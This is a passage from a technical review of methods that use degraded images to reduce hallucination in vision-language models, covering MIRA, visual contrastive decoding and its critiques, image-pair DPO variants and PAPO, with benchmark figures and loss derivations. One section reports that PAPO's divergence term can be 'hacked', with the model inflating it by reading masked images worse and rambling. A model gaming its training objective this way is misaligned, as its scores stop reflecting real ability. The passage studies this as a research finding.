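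where $r_{\mathrm{format}}$ checks the layout of the response, $r_{\mathrm{acc}}$ checks the answer, and $r_{\mathrm{cor}}$ is the share of inserted errors that the response explicitly corrects. A well-formatted response that answers 37 and rejects the false reading earns 1.6. One that answers 37 without mentioning the error earns 1.4, and one that answers 31 earns 0.4. A group in which every answer is right can therefore still produce a learning signal.

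On four mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 57.2 after MIRA, about 7 points above the original model. Ordinary GRPO reached 55.6, so MIRA accounts for about 1.6 points of that gain. Some of those 1.6 points may come from having more training data, because MIRA adds altered examples to the original set, making it 50% larger.

As with NoisyGRPO, the corruption didn't help by itself. Training with misleading text but without reminders or the correction reward gave an average of 55.1, slightly below GRPO. Adding reminders to half the rollouts raised the average to 56.7, but adding them to all rollouts raised it only to 55.8. Yin and colleagues say that without reminders the model learns to ignore the inserted description and answer directly, which earns the same accuracy reward.

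They also argue that the false description works better when presented as the model's own words than as part of the user's question. But their comparison includes the reminders only in the first version. Without reminders, the average on the same four benchmarks is 55.1 for the first version and 55.5 for the second, so presenting the description as the model's own words has no clear benefit.

MIRA, unlike NoisyRollout and NoisyGRPO, was also tested on the kind of corruption used in training. It raised accuracy from 19.5% to 50.7% on inputs with a misleading description, and from 43.5% to 68.7% on normal inputs. Most of the improvement is therefore general, though the gap between the two conditions also narrowed from 24 percentage points to 18.

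Training a model to doubt what it has just written can also make it abandon a correct reading. On MathVerse, false corrections rose from 12 in 3,940 responses with GRPO to 42 with MIRA, which is still only about 1%, and overall accuracy went up. But those images were clean, and Yin and colleagues didn't test MIRA on degraded ones, such as a blurred price tag, where a second look might not settle which reading was right.

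## Contrasting clean and degraded outputs: decoding and preference pairs

Reinforcement learning methods use degraded images mainly to vary a model's outputs or to penalise inconsistency. Other methods compare the outputs for the clean and degraded images to judge which words the image supports. If adding noise to the image makes a word less likely, the image probably supported it. Otherwise, the word probably came from the language prior, meaning what the model would answer from the text alone. A developer can use this difference during decoding, without any training, or to build preference pairs for DPO.

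### Visual contrastive decoding

Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, introduced the version without training, known as VCD. It runs the model on two images at every step of the response. One is the original, and the other has diffusion noise, which blends the image with random values:

$$T_s(I) = \sqrt{k_s}\,I + \sqrt{1-k_s}\,\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1).$$

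The number $k_s$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the number of noise steps $s$ rises. VCD then combines the model's logits, the raw scores that a softmax turns into probabilities:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{VCD}}(y) = (1+\alpha)\,\ell(y \mid I, q) - \alpha\,\ell(y \mid T_s(I), q).$$

Leng and colleagues illustrate the idea with a photo of a black banana. As they added noise, "black" became less probable, and the usual banana colours, "yellow" and "green", became more probable. Suppose (with invented numbers) that "yellow" has a logit of 2.0 on the clean photo and "black" has 1.9, so the wrong word is slightly more probable. On the noisy copy, "yellow" rises to 2.4 and "black" falls to 0.9. With $\alpha = 1$, VCD gives "yellow" a score of 2 × 2.0 − 2.4 = 1.6 and "black" a score of 2 × 1.9 − 0.9 = 2.9. If these were the only candidates, the probability of "yellow" would fall from 52% to 21%.

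Subtraction can also promote nonsense words. A word with a logit of −3 on the clean photo and −9 on the noisy one ends up at 3.0, ahead of "black", although it was very unlikely on both photos. VCD therefore applies a plausibility constraint, keeping only words whose probability on the clean photo is at least a tenth of the top word's. This removes the nonsense word, whose probability is only 0.7% of the top word's.

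On POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about objects, VCD raised the F1 score by up to 7.4 points across the models LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL. Leng and colleagues compared it with plain sampling, in which the model draws each word at random according to its probabilities. This baseline matters because VCD can make the model favor its top word more strongly without making it rely more on the image. For example, if the noise makes every word equally likely, VCD subtracts the same number from every logit. That subtraction doesn't affect the probabilities, so with $\alpha = 1$ VCD only doubles the gaps between the clean logits. This is the same as halving the sampling temperature, so the model picks its top word more often whether or not the image supports it.

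### Two other explanations for the gains

*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) compares VCD with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable word. The comparison uses POPE sets in which "yes" is the correct answer to half the questions. On one set, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" 39.2% of the time with greedy decoding. VCD raised this to 46.4%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On another set, the model already answered "yes" too often, 54.0% of the time. VCD raised this to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

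The shift arises because the model, when given only the noisy images, said "yes" to just 28.2% of the questions in the first set and 41.3% in the second. Fauzan and Surya saw the same drift towards "no" in heavy fog. The noise mostly made the model miss objects, although it was meant to make the model invent them. Subtracting this bias towards "no" pushes the final answers towards "yes". Yin and colleagues got similar gains by adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, which can't have improved the model's use of the image.

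Their other explanation concerns the plausibility constraint. In one example, the model gives the correct answer "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, so plain sampling would answer wrongly 8.8% of the time. The constraint removes every word with less than a tenth of the top word's probability, here 9.12%. This eliminates "yes", so the model always answers correctly, and the noisy image plays no part in the improvement.

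*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta et al., 2026) examines the questions that LLaVA-1.5-7B answered with "yes", of which 257 were about absent objects and 3,453 about present ones. A useful correction would push the wrong answers towards "no", but VCD pushed 96.5% of them further towards "yes", by an average of 3.3 in log-odds, compared with 3.6 for the correct answers. Ranking the answers by the size of the push separated wrong from correct ones barely better than chance.

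They also added one constant to the model's preference for "yes" on all 9,000 questions. The best constant reached 86.9% accuracy, compared with 85.5% for greedy decoding, and beat VCD and two related methods. The researchers chose the constant by its score on the same questions, so 86.9% is slightly optimistic. The result still shows that an adjustment containing no information about any image can produce a gain of this size.

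For open-ended descriptions, the evidence suggests that the constraint is responsible. The table shows the percentage of descriptions that mention at least one object absent from the photo, based on 500 photos per model.

| Decoding method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD, including the constraint | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
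| Constraint alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so no single comparison between VCD and the constraint alone is decisive. But the constraint alone did better in all three models, which suggests that subtracting the noisy output cancels some of the constraint's benefit. When Bendre and colleagues replaced VCD's adjustment with small random numbers and kept the constraint, LLaVA's rate was 51.4%, close to the result for the constraint alone.

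They also report that VCD made 66.5% of the hallucinated objects in LLaVA's descriptions more likely, compared with 61.1% of the real ones. This evidence is weaker if LLaVA generated the descriptions with VCD, because the words VCD boosts are more likely to appear in them.

### Contrasts that do favour the right object

The critiques count strongly against noisy pixels as the source of the contrast, but less strongly against other ways of weakening the visual input. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, tested several on 2,000 photos. Each question offers five objects, and in the main test only one is in the photo. The benchmark reads the logits before any constraint removes candidates. For a real object $g$ and an absent one $h$, it computes

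$$\big[\ell(g \mid I) - \ell(g \mid I')\big] - \big[\ell(h \mid I) - \ell(h \mid I')\big],$$

where $I'$ stands for the weakened input. A positive value means that the contrast helps the real object. In the banana example, the value is (1.9 − 0.9) − (2.0 − 2.4) = 1.4, which is exactly how far "black" moves relative to "yellow", from 0.1 behind to 1.3 ahead.

The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The last column shows how often the contrast favoured the real object over the absent ones on average.

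| Method | What it changes for the contrast | Accuracy, α = 1 (%) | Accuracy, α = 3 (%) | Favours the real object (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 71.1 | 71.1 | – |
| VCD | Pixels | 69.2 | 63.3 | 41.6 |
| ICD | Instruction | 77.5 | 83.2 | 93.6 |
| SID | Selection of image tokens | 81.5 | 77.2 | 74.7 |
| AvisC | Internal image features | 83.1 | 87.2 | 98.3 |

VCD corrected 62 wrong answers but made 100 correct answers wrong. Raising $\alpha$ enlarges the adjustment without changing its direction, so it made VCD worse and AvisC better. SID makes large adjustments that usually help but are sometimes in the wrong direction, and it also got worse at $\alpha = 3$.

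VCD lowered accuracy in all four models that Chen and colleagues tested on these questions, while SID and AvisC raised it in all four. ICD, which puts a misleading instruction before the question, helped LLaVA but lowered the accuracy of InstructBLIP-7B from 47.2% to 41.7%.

These results conflict less with those of Bendre and colleagues than the two papers' conclusions suggest. In the yes-or-no test, SID pushed answers towards "yes" by 3.1 when the object was present and 1.6 when it was absent. So SID does distinguish present objects from absent ones, but the general push towards "yes" hides this. When the model has to choose between objects, any push shared by all the options cancels out and only the difference counts. Bendre and colleagues are right that a higher POPE score doesn't prove better grounding, but their broader conclusion, that contrastive decoding doesn't reduce hallucination,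 is too strong for SID and AvisC.

### Rejecting a response to a damaged image

Preference training can build the contrast into the model's weights, so the trained model needs only one forward pass per token. One approach pairs two responses to the same question. The model generates the rejected response $y_l$ from the degraded image, and the chosen response $y_w$ comes from the clean image or a human label. The standard DPO loss then scores both responses given the clean image.

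Four methods from 2024 get rejected responses this way. SeVa uses the response to the original image as the chosen one and the response to an altered copy as the rejected one, so it needs no labels. STIC gets its chosen descriptions from a careful step-by-step prompt and its rejected ones from corrupted images or misleading prompts. POVID and BPO also use distorted images, and both get additional rejected responses by having a language model write plausible errors into good answers.

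The damaged image doesn't appear in the loss. If the model reads a sharp price tag as 37 and a blurred copy as 31, training teaches it to prefer 37 to 31 on the sharp photo but doesn't teach it what to answer on the blurred one. NoisyRollout treats its noisy rollouts in much the same way, except that it uses a label to decide which responses are wrong.

Without a label, there is no check on whether the model's response to the clean image is correct. If the model misreads the tag in the clean image as 31 but reads the blurred copy correctly, SeVa marks the mistake as the preferred response. If the blur is so light that both responses are the same, the model learns nothing from the pair.

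Response pairs have a more general weakness, which Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, make precise. They split the model's preference for one response over the other into two parts:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid I, q)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid I, q)} = \underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid q)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid q)}}_{\text{from the text alone}} + \underbrace{\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid I, q)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid q)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid I, q)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid q)}\right]}_{\text{added by the image}}.$$

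Training can increase the total by changing only the first part. The model might learn that 37 is a more common price than 31, which lowers the loss on this pair without making it better at reading price tags.

### Preferring the clean image

An image pair keeps the response fixed and changes the image. The same response should be more probable given the clean image than given the damaged one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{img}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid I, q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid I, q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid T_s(I), q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid T_s(I), q)}\right).$$

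Making "37" more probable regardless of the image raises both terms equally, so it can't lower this loss. AdPO also compares two images but pairs each with a different response. Some reinforcement-learning methods similarly reward a large KL divergence between the outputs for a clean and a masked image.

The two losses can fall by the same amount for very different reasons. Suppose the reference model gives "37" a probability of 0.9 on the sharp photo and 0.6 on the blurred one, and gives "31" a probability of 0.1 on the sharp photo. Training raises "37" to 0.95 on the sharp photo. For the response pair, suppose that "31" falls to 0.05 there. For the image pair, suppose that "37" falls to 0.3 on the blurred photo. In both cases the margin before multiplying by $\beta$ is

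$$\log\frac{0.95}{0.9} - \log\frac{1}{2} = 0.05 + 0.69 = 0.75.$$

At $\beta = 0.5$, each loss falls from 0.69 to 0.52. Training on the response pair has made the model less likely to misread the tag in the sharp photo, while training on the image pair has made it less likely to read the tag correctly in the blurred one. The second change is desirable only if the blur makes the tag hard to read.

The margin can also grow when the response becomes less probable on the damaged image, even if it becomes no more probable on the clean one. mDPO, an early method that uses image pairs, therefore adds a term that discourages the chosen response from becoming less probable on the clean image. *RE-ALIGN* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that mDPO makes its rejected images by randomly cropping the originals.

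*CHiP* (Fu, Huangfu and colleagues, 2025) combines an image pair with three versions of the text preference. One covers the whole response, another gives extra weight to the phrases that human editors corrected, and the third works token by token. The training set has about 5,000 examples. Object HalBench checks descriptions of 300 images for objects that are absent from the image. LLaVA-1.6 mentioned such an object in 14.1% of its descriptions, compared with 11.0% after ordinary DPO and 4.9% after CHiP.

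The image pair contributed to this, but how much is unclear. Removing it from the full method raised the rate from 4.9% to 9.2%, a difference of about two standard errors. Adding it to ordinary DPO without the finer text losses lowered the rate only from 11.0% to 9.8%, a difference of about four descriptions.

OViP creates a new rejected image from the model's own mistake. The model writes 16 responses, a language model scores them against a reference answer, and a second prompt turns a bad response into a description for an image generator. If the model misread a 37 on the tag as 31, the generator draws a tag with 31 on it. The answer "37" is wrong for the new image, so it is correct to make it less probable for that image. With a blurred copy of the original, whether "37" should become less probable depends on how much evidence of the number remains.

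Liu and colleagues' loss for these images also includes the response's probability without any image. It adds a preference for the real photo over no photo, weighted by $\beta_1$, to a preference for no photo over the generated one, weighted by $\beta_2$. They set both weights to 0.1, so the terms without an image cancel, leaving the same loss as CHiP's.

### Which damaged image teaches most

Fu and colleagues compared five kinds of rejected image in LLaVA-1.6. The first row below comes from their separate test without the image pair. MMHal-Bench has 96 questions, and GPT-4 judges the answers.

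| Rejected image in CHiP | Object HalBench, descriptions with an absent object (%) | MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No image pair | 9.2 | 42.4 |
| Diffusion noise, 500 steps | 4.9 | 39.6 |
| Random crop | 5.8 | 40.6 |
| Rotation by 10 to 80 degrees | 7.8 | 43.8 |
| Black image | 9.4 | 43.8 |
| Unrelated photo | 10.9 | 41.7 |

On Object HalBench, a black image or an unrelated photo did no better than leaving out the image pair. Noise and cropping both helped, and their results differed by about three descriptions. The researchers varied the amount of noise and found 500 steps best. They suggest that with fewer steps the damaged image still fits the response, while with more steps the model can tell the images apart too easily. They chose 500 steps using Object HalBench itself, so the 4.9% probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is.

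PEA-DPO is designed to remove the content that matters most. It makes 30 copies of each photo, masks a different random 9% of each copy, and compares the copies with the original using CLIP's image encoder. The copy whose features are least similar to the original's becomes the rejected image. Feng and colleagues compared this way of choosing the rejected image with four others in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Rejected image in PEA-DPO | MMHal-Bench score (0 to 6) | MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination (%) | AMBER, absent objects among those mentioned (%) |
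|---|---|---|---|
| No image pair | 2.81 | 38 | 2.5 |
| Mask chosen with CLIP, 9% | 3.03 | 36 | 1.9 |
| Black image | 2.90 | 41 | 2.4 |
| Random crop | 2.69 | 42 | 2.1 |
| Random blocks, 30% | 2.64 | 42 | 2.8 |
| Rotation by 10 to 80 degrees | 2.47 | 46 | 2.6 |

The chosen mask was best on every measure. The comparison with random blocks is the most informative, because they cover more than three times as much of the image and still work less well. On AMBER, a benchmark of 1,004 image descriptions, 10.3% of responses contained a hallucination with the chosen mask and 14.1% with random blocks, a difference of about two and a half standard errors. On MMHal-Bench, the chosen mask's lead over the black image and the crop is five or six questions, which could be chance.

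CHiP favours diffusion noise and PEA-DPO favours targeted masks, but neither tested the other's choice, so nobody has compared the two directly. The studies agree that rotation is a poor choice, perhaps because it leaves nearly all the evidence in place. They disagree about black images, but they also use different models, data and losses. The best rejected image may be one that still looks like the original scene but no longer supports the response. A model can detect a black image without examining any details, while with a lightly damaged image, training lowers the probability of a response that the image still supports.

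PEA-DPO uses CLIP to select its masks, and the selection doesn't depend on the question or the response. In a photo of a shop, covering the shopkeeper probably changes the features more than covering a price tag does, so the method would mask the shopkeeper even when the question is about the price.

PEA-DPO also requires an extreme difference between a response's probabilities on the clean and masked images. It drops the reference model and compares average log-probabilities per token. The loss reaches zero only when this average is 4.5 higher with the clean image, which means that each token must on average be 90 times as probable. If the model answers "37" with a probability of 0.9 on the clean photo, that probability must fall to 0.01 on the masked one. In a long description, words such as "the" hardly depend on the image, and much of the description remains true when a mask covers 9%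 of the photo. The loss therefore keeps making correct words less likely on the masked image, although its small weight of 0.2 limits this effect.

### Fewer mistakes or shorter lists

A model can avoid naming absent objects by naming fewer objects. CHiP lowered LLaVA-1.6's coverage of AMBER's annotated objects from 61.0% to 57.8%, and PEA-DPO lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's coverage from 51.0% to 46.7%. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their model avoids uncertain statements.

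Liu and colleagues propose an F1 score that combines the share of mentioned objects that are present in the image with the share of annotated objects that the response mentions. On the published AMBER figures, CHiP lowers this score from 73.3 to 72.2, while ordinary DPO raises it to 74.0. PEA-DPO lowers it from 65.7 to 63.3. The CHiP and PEA-DPO models make far fewer false statements, but their descriptions are no better on a measure that also counts omissions. They may still be preferable for someone who relies on every object the model names.

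In OViP's experiments, LLaVA-1.5-7B's F1 was 65.0 before training, 64.7 after training with mDPO and 66.7 after training with OViP. OViP also raised the combined accuracy on four general benchmarks by 0.9 points, while mDPO lowered it by 3.1. The rejected images may not be the reason for OViP's better results, because OViP generates new pairs as the model changes and mDPO used a fixed set. However, a version of DPO with updated response pairs and no image pairs had an F1 of 64.6, which suggests that updating alone doesn't explain the gain. On Object HalBench, 33% of OViP's descriptions mentioned an object that wasn't in the image, compared with 25% of mDPO's, so OViP's advantage depends on using a metric that gives credit for completeness.

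These tests all use clean images, so they don't measure how well a model reads noisy photos after training has made correct responses to them less probable.

### Preference pairs for noisy images

Preference training can also demand the opposite, a correct answer on the damaged image. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *P2-DPO*, do this with pairs in which the model writes both responses. It writes the rejected one from an image with Gaussian noise, and the chosen one from the clean image with VCD-style decoding. The loss then shows the model the noisy image for both:

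$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rob}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid T_s(I), q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid T_s(I), q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid T_s(I), q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid T_s(I), q)}\right).$$

Suppose the model answers "37" from the clean tag and "31" from the noisy one, and gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 on the noisy tag. Changing these to 0.75 and 0.25 doubles the odds of "37" and lowers P2-DPO's loss. CHiP's image pair would instead lower the probability of "37" on the noisy tag. Both methods use DPO and aim to reduce hallucination, but P2-DPO trains the model to give the same answer on both images, while CHiP trains it to give different ones.

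P2-DPO's approach makes sense as long as the digits remain legible. Before training, a filter removes pairs whose text is unnatural or whose responses differ too much or too little in probability. The filter doesn't check whether the noisy image still contains the answer, so the model may learn to guess.

P2-DPO's other pairs concern details that the model attends to but misinterprets. An attention map identifies the region that seems to matter. The model generates the chosen response from the image plus an enlarged crop of that region, and the rejected response from the image with the region partly erased. The DPO loss then conditions both responses on the original image, as for any response pair. An additional "calibration loss" makes the chosen response more probable with the crop than with the region partly erased, which amounts to an image pair. P2-DPO therefore combines all three ways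 of using damaged images in preference training.

On POPE with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.2, P2-DPO's F1 score was over 4 points higher than that of the original LLaVA-1.5-7B. The test used the same kind of damage as training, and Zhang and colleagues don't report results for blur or compression. Some of the gain could also come from answering "yes" more often. Noise usually makes models answer "no" too often, while the decoding method used to produce the chosen responses tends to make them answer "yes". Reporting the share of "yes" answers at each noise level would help to separate this effect from better reading of the images.

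The robustness pairs also help on clean images. The full method raised LLaVA's average POPE score from 85.1 to 87.4, but without these pairs it reached only 85.3. The pairs also raised accuracy on HallusionBench's groups of related questions from 21.0% to 26.4%, a gain that a bias towards answering "yes" is less likely to explain. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a more recent model, the full method raised the POPE score by 1.3 points.

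### Unrealistic mistakes and easy ones

Xing and colleagues object that corrupted images produce unnatural hallucinations. Their method, Re-Align, removes the words for objects, attributes and relations from a good description and has a model fill the gaps using a similar photo from the training set. The result is a fluent description with believable errors. The similar photo also serves as the rejected image in an image pair.

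The comparison with earlier methods gives this objection limited support. On POPE's three sets, Re-Align scored 0.1 to 0.4 points higher than POVID in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.5 to 1.5 points higher than STIC in a version of LLaVA-1.6. With 3,000 questions per set, the standard error of a single score is about 0.6 points. Re-Align's chosen descriptions also come from a more advanced model, so their higher quality could explain some of the gain.

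One reply is that the model at least produces the responses to noisy images itself. P2-DPO's developers argue that such errors suit DPO better than corrections by people, which may use wording the model would never produce. But errors that the model makes naturally in heavy noise can still be rare on clean photos. Yin and colleagues found that noise mostly made LLaVA deny that objects were present. On yes-or-no questions, noise may therefore produce rejected responses with the opposite error from the one developers want to remove.

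A realistic appearance is not enough to make an image a good rejected example. In CHiP's comparison, using unrelated photos as the rejected images gave the worst results on Object HalBench, even though the photos were realistic.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues raise a different problem in *Dynamics-Aware Preference Optimization for Vision-Language Models*: many rejected responses are too easy to reject. DPO gives less weight to a pair as its margin grows, but the margin measures change from the reference model, so every pair starts with the same weight, even if the reference model already ranks it correctly by a wide gap. For example, lowering the probability of "37" from 0.01 to 0.001 on a black image adds as much to the margin as lowering it from 0.6 to 0.06 on a blurred one, but it teaches the model almost nothing.

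Their remedy, CW-DPO, reduces the influence of rejected responses that the model already finds unlikely. It multiplies the rejected term in the DPO loss by

$$w = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar\ell(y_l) - \ell_{\mathrm{floor}}}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\bar\ell(y_l)$ is the response's average log-probability per token, $\ell_{\mathrm{floor}}$ sets the level below which a response counts as easy, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the weight changes. With a floor of −3 and $\tau = 1$ (values chosen for illustration), a tempting misreading with an average of −1 gets a weight of 0.88. An absurd one with an average of −7 gets 0.02.

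Zhang and colleagues report that CW-DPO halved the number of training steps and raised accuracy on MMMU, a set of university-level questions, by 2.4 points. Their rejected responses contain small written errors, such as "two women" in place of "two men", so the results apply to damaged images only by analogy. The same weight could be applied to the damaged-image term of an image pair. It would nearly remove that term for a black image, because the response is already improbable there, and leave it almost unchanged for a moderately blurred one. It wouldn't protect a correct reading of a lightly blurred tag, because "37" is still probable there and the loss would lower its probability at nearly full strength.

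## Rewarding dependence on the image

Image pairs in DPO train a model to assign a lower probability to a response when the image no longer supports it. *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (PAPO) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning.

Its developers first trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with ordinary GRPO on ViRL39K, a set of about 39,000 reasoning questions with checkable answers, and sorted 200 of the model's wrong answers by hand. They attributed 67% of the errors to perception, such as attaching the label x to the wrong side of a figure. The rest were errors in logic or arithmetic, or final answers that contradicted the model's working. The sample comes from one small model and mostly from mathematics with diagrams, so the share of perception errors could be quite different for larger models or everyday photos.

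GRPO gives a model some incentive to base its responses on the image, because a model that misreads a diagram usually gets the answer wrong and loses the reward. The developers' claim that it gives no such incentive is therefore too strong. But GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so it can't single out the misreading.

### The term that PAPO maximises

PAPO divides each training image into squares of 14 × 14 pixels and blacks out each square with a probability of 60%. The model writes its responses from the clean image, as in GRPO. Teacher forcing then scores the same words with the masked image, which gives the ratio

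$$r = \frac{\pi_\theta(o \mid I, q)}{\pi_\theta(o \mid I_{\mathrm{mask}}, q)}$$

for a response $o$. At $r = 2$ the response is twice as probable with the full image, and at $r = 1$ the mask makes no difference. To the objective that GRPO maximises, PAPO adds

$$\gamma\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid I, q)\ \|\ \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid I_{\mathrm{mask}}, q)\big),$$

with a weight $\gamma$ of 0.01 or 0.02.

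PAPO applies the term to every response, right or wrong. If the model misreads the sharp price tag as 31 and the mask makes "31" less probable, PAPO rewards the misreading for depending on the image. Only the ordinary accuracy reward counts against the wrong answer.

There are too many possible responses to sum over, so the trainer estimates the divergence from the tokens the model sampled. PAPO's published formula for the estimate is $r - \log r - 1$, which gives 0.19 at a ratio of 0.5, zero at 1, and 0.31 at 2.

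The formula comes from Schulman's *Approximating KL Divergence* (2020), but PAPO inverts the ratio. Schulman estimates $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$ using samples from $q$ and defines the ratio as $p/q$, with the sampling distribution in the denominator. The simplest estimate, $-\log(p/q)$, is correct on average but noisy and often negative. Adding $p/q - 1$, which averages zero over samples from $q$, reduces the noise and keeps the estimate nonnegative. PAPO samples with the clean image as input, so the probability given the clean image should be in the denominator.

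| Probability with the clean image ÷ probability with the mask | PAPO's printed formula | Schulman's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

The difference doesn't average out. In the earlier price tag example, where the damage lowers the probability of "37" from 0.9 to 0.6, the true divergence is 0.23. Schulman's formula averages 0.23 over samples from the clean tag, and the printed one averages 0.15. According to PyTorch's documentation for the same estimator, *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the result with tokens from any other distribution is still a non-negative measure of difference, but it estimates neither KL divergence.

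The error may be only in the paper's notation. If the code repeats it, it affects training, because the two formulas have different gradients. With respect to $\log r$, the printed estimate has slope $r - 1$ and Schulman's has slope $1 - 1/r$. For a token that is ten times as probable with the image, those slopes are 9 and 0.9. The printed version therefore gives the largest gradients to the tokens that already depend most on the image, and those gradients grow without limit as $r$ increases.

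Both versions also reward differences in the wrong direction, where the image makes the model's own words less probable. At a ratio of 0.5, for example, the estimate rises if the ratio falls further.

### How much PAPO improves accuracy

With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, PAPO raised the average score on nine tests from 58.8 to 61.7. About 60% of that gain came from one test, which involves counting objects in computer-generated scenes.

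| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | All nine scores | Counting | The other eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 58.8 | 73.9 | 56.9 |
| PAPO | 61.7 | 89.8 | 58.1 |
| PAPO, run that collapsed | 59.4 | 92.5 | 55.2 |

The last row comes from a run with a weaker safeguard, in which training broke down in its later stages. A damaged model can evidently still score well on counting, since this run has the highest counting score of the three. It also beats GRPO on the overall average, although it is worse than GRPO on the other eight scores taken together.

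PAPO's largest gain in overall average, a relative 17.5%, is over DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the penalty for moving away from the reference model and skips questions whose rollouts are all right or all wrong. At 7B, the DAPO run collapsed and ended with an average of 55.0, against PAPO's 63.2. When the researchers added an entropy penalty to DAPO to delay the collapse, it reached 62.3. Most of PAPO's 8-point lead therefore came from DAPO's collapse, and its lead over the steadier run is 0.9 points.

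At 7B, removing the reference penalty also closes most of the gap between GRPO and PAPO. Without it, GRPO scores 61.3 and PAPO scores 61.5. PAPO has a clearer advantage with smaller models. At 3B, also without the penalty, GRPO scores 50.2 and PAPO scores 53.2. With Qwen3-VL-2B, PAPO gained 2.5 points over ordinary GRPO, and almost none of that gain came from counting.

The developers also repeated their audit and reported 30.5% fewer perception errors. Of 60 questions on which the GRPO model had made such an error, PAPO answered 41% correctly and made another perception error on 24%. The GRPO model would probably also have answered some of them correctly on a second attempt, because it samples its answers. Rerunning it on the same 60 questions would show how many.

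PAPO can also be combined with NoisyRollout. With a 3B model, the average was 49.9 with PAPO, 50.6 with NoisyRollout and 51.9 with both. The two don't conflict because NoisyRollout never specifies what the model should output for the noisy image.

### Raising the divergence without seeing better

The KL divergence has no upper limit, and a model can raise it by getting worse at reading masked images. In the price tag example, suppose the model still gives "37" a probability of 0.9 on the clean tag, but its probability on the masked tag falls from 0.6 to 0.01. The divergence rises from 0.23 to 3.8, even though the model reads the clean tag no better.

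The PAPO paper calls this kind of over-optimisation hacking. With a weight of 0.02 and no safeguard, the 7B model began to insert unrelated words and numbers into its reasoning. GPT-4.1-mini, acting as a judge, rated its responses about 18% less relevant to the question than those of the GRPO model. The divergence also varied 8.4 times as much from token to token. One plausible reason is that a mask can easily change the probability of an unlikely word by a large factor.

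Collapse was more likely with a larger model, a larger weight or a completely black image. With the 3B model, a weight of 0.02 worked well, but 0.04 cut the average score to 34.4, which is 13.5 points below GRPO's.

The safeguard is a "double entropy loss". The developers had noticed that the entropy of the model's next-word predictions rose on both the clean and masked images as training collapsed. They therefore subtract both entropies from the objective, each with a weight of 0.03 or 0.05. (The paper prints the entropy estimate as $\log \pi_\theta$ without its minus sign, which would reverse the effect.)

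On the clean image, the loss favours words that the model is sure of, which discourages rambling. On the masked image, it does something less obvious. The trainer computes that "entropy" from a response that the model wrote from the clean image, and on average this gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid I, q)}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(o \mid I_{\mathrm{mask}}, q)\big] = \mathcal{H}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid I, q)\big] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid I, q)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid I_{\mathrm{mask}}, q)\big).$$

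The second term on the right is the divergence that PAPO is designed to raise. At 7B, PAPO adds it with a weight of 0.02 and the safeguard subtracts it with a weight of 0.05. The sampled estimates won't cancel this neatly in training, especially with the inverted ratio, but the opposing weights make it unclear how much the 7B objective rewards dependence on the image, if at all.

The developers' comparison of safeguards suggests that the clean part matters more for stability than the masked part. The clean part alone prevented the collapse and gave an average of 61.1, while the masked part alone only delayed it. Using both gave an average of 61.7. A larger reference penalty also prevented the collapse, with an average of 60.4.

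### Choosing the tokens that should depend on the image

PAPO applies its term to every token, including words like "therefore" that have little to do with the image. Three methods from 2026 use the comparison with a damaged input more selectively.

Long responses tend to drift away from the image. *Reflection Anchors for Propagation-Aware Visual Retention in Long-Chain Multimodal Reasoning* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with RAPO, a method that trains only on the 20% of tokens where the model is least certain what to write next. These "reflection anchors" are often words such as "examine", "reconsider" and "instead", which steer the next step of the reasoning.

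The choice rests on a lower bound for how much a small change at one token can increase the image's influence on the rest of the response. Apart from constants, the bound grows with

$$\max\big(0,\ e^{\mathcal{H}} - 2\big)\,\sqrt{D},$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of the next token and $D$ is the divergence between the continuations with and without the image. The quantity $e^{\mathcal{H}}$ is roughly the number of words the model is choosing among, so the first factor is zero unless there are more than two.

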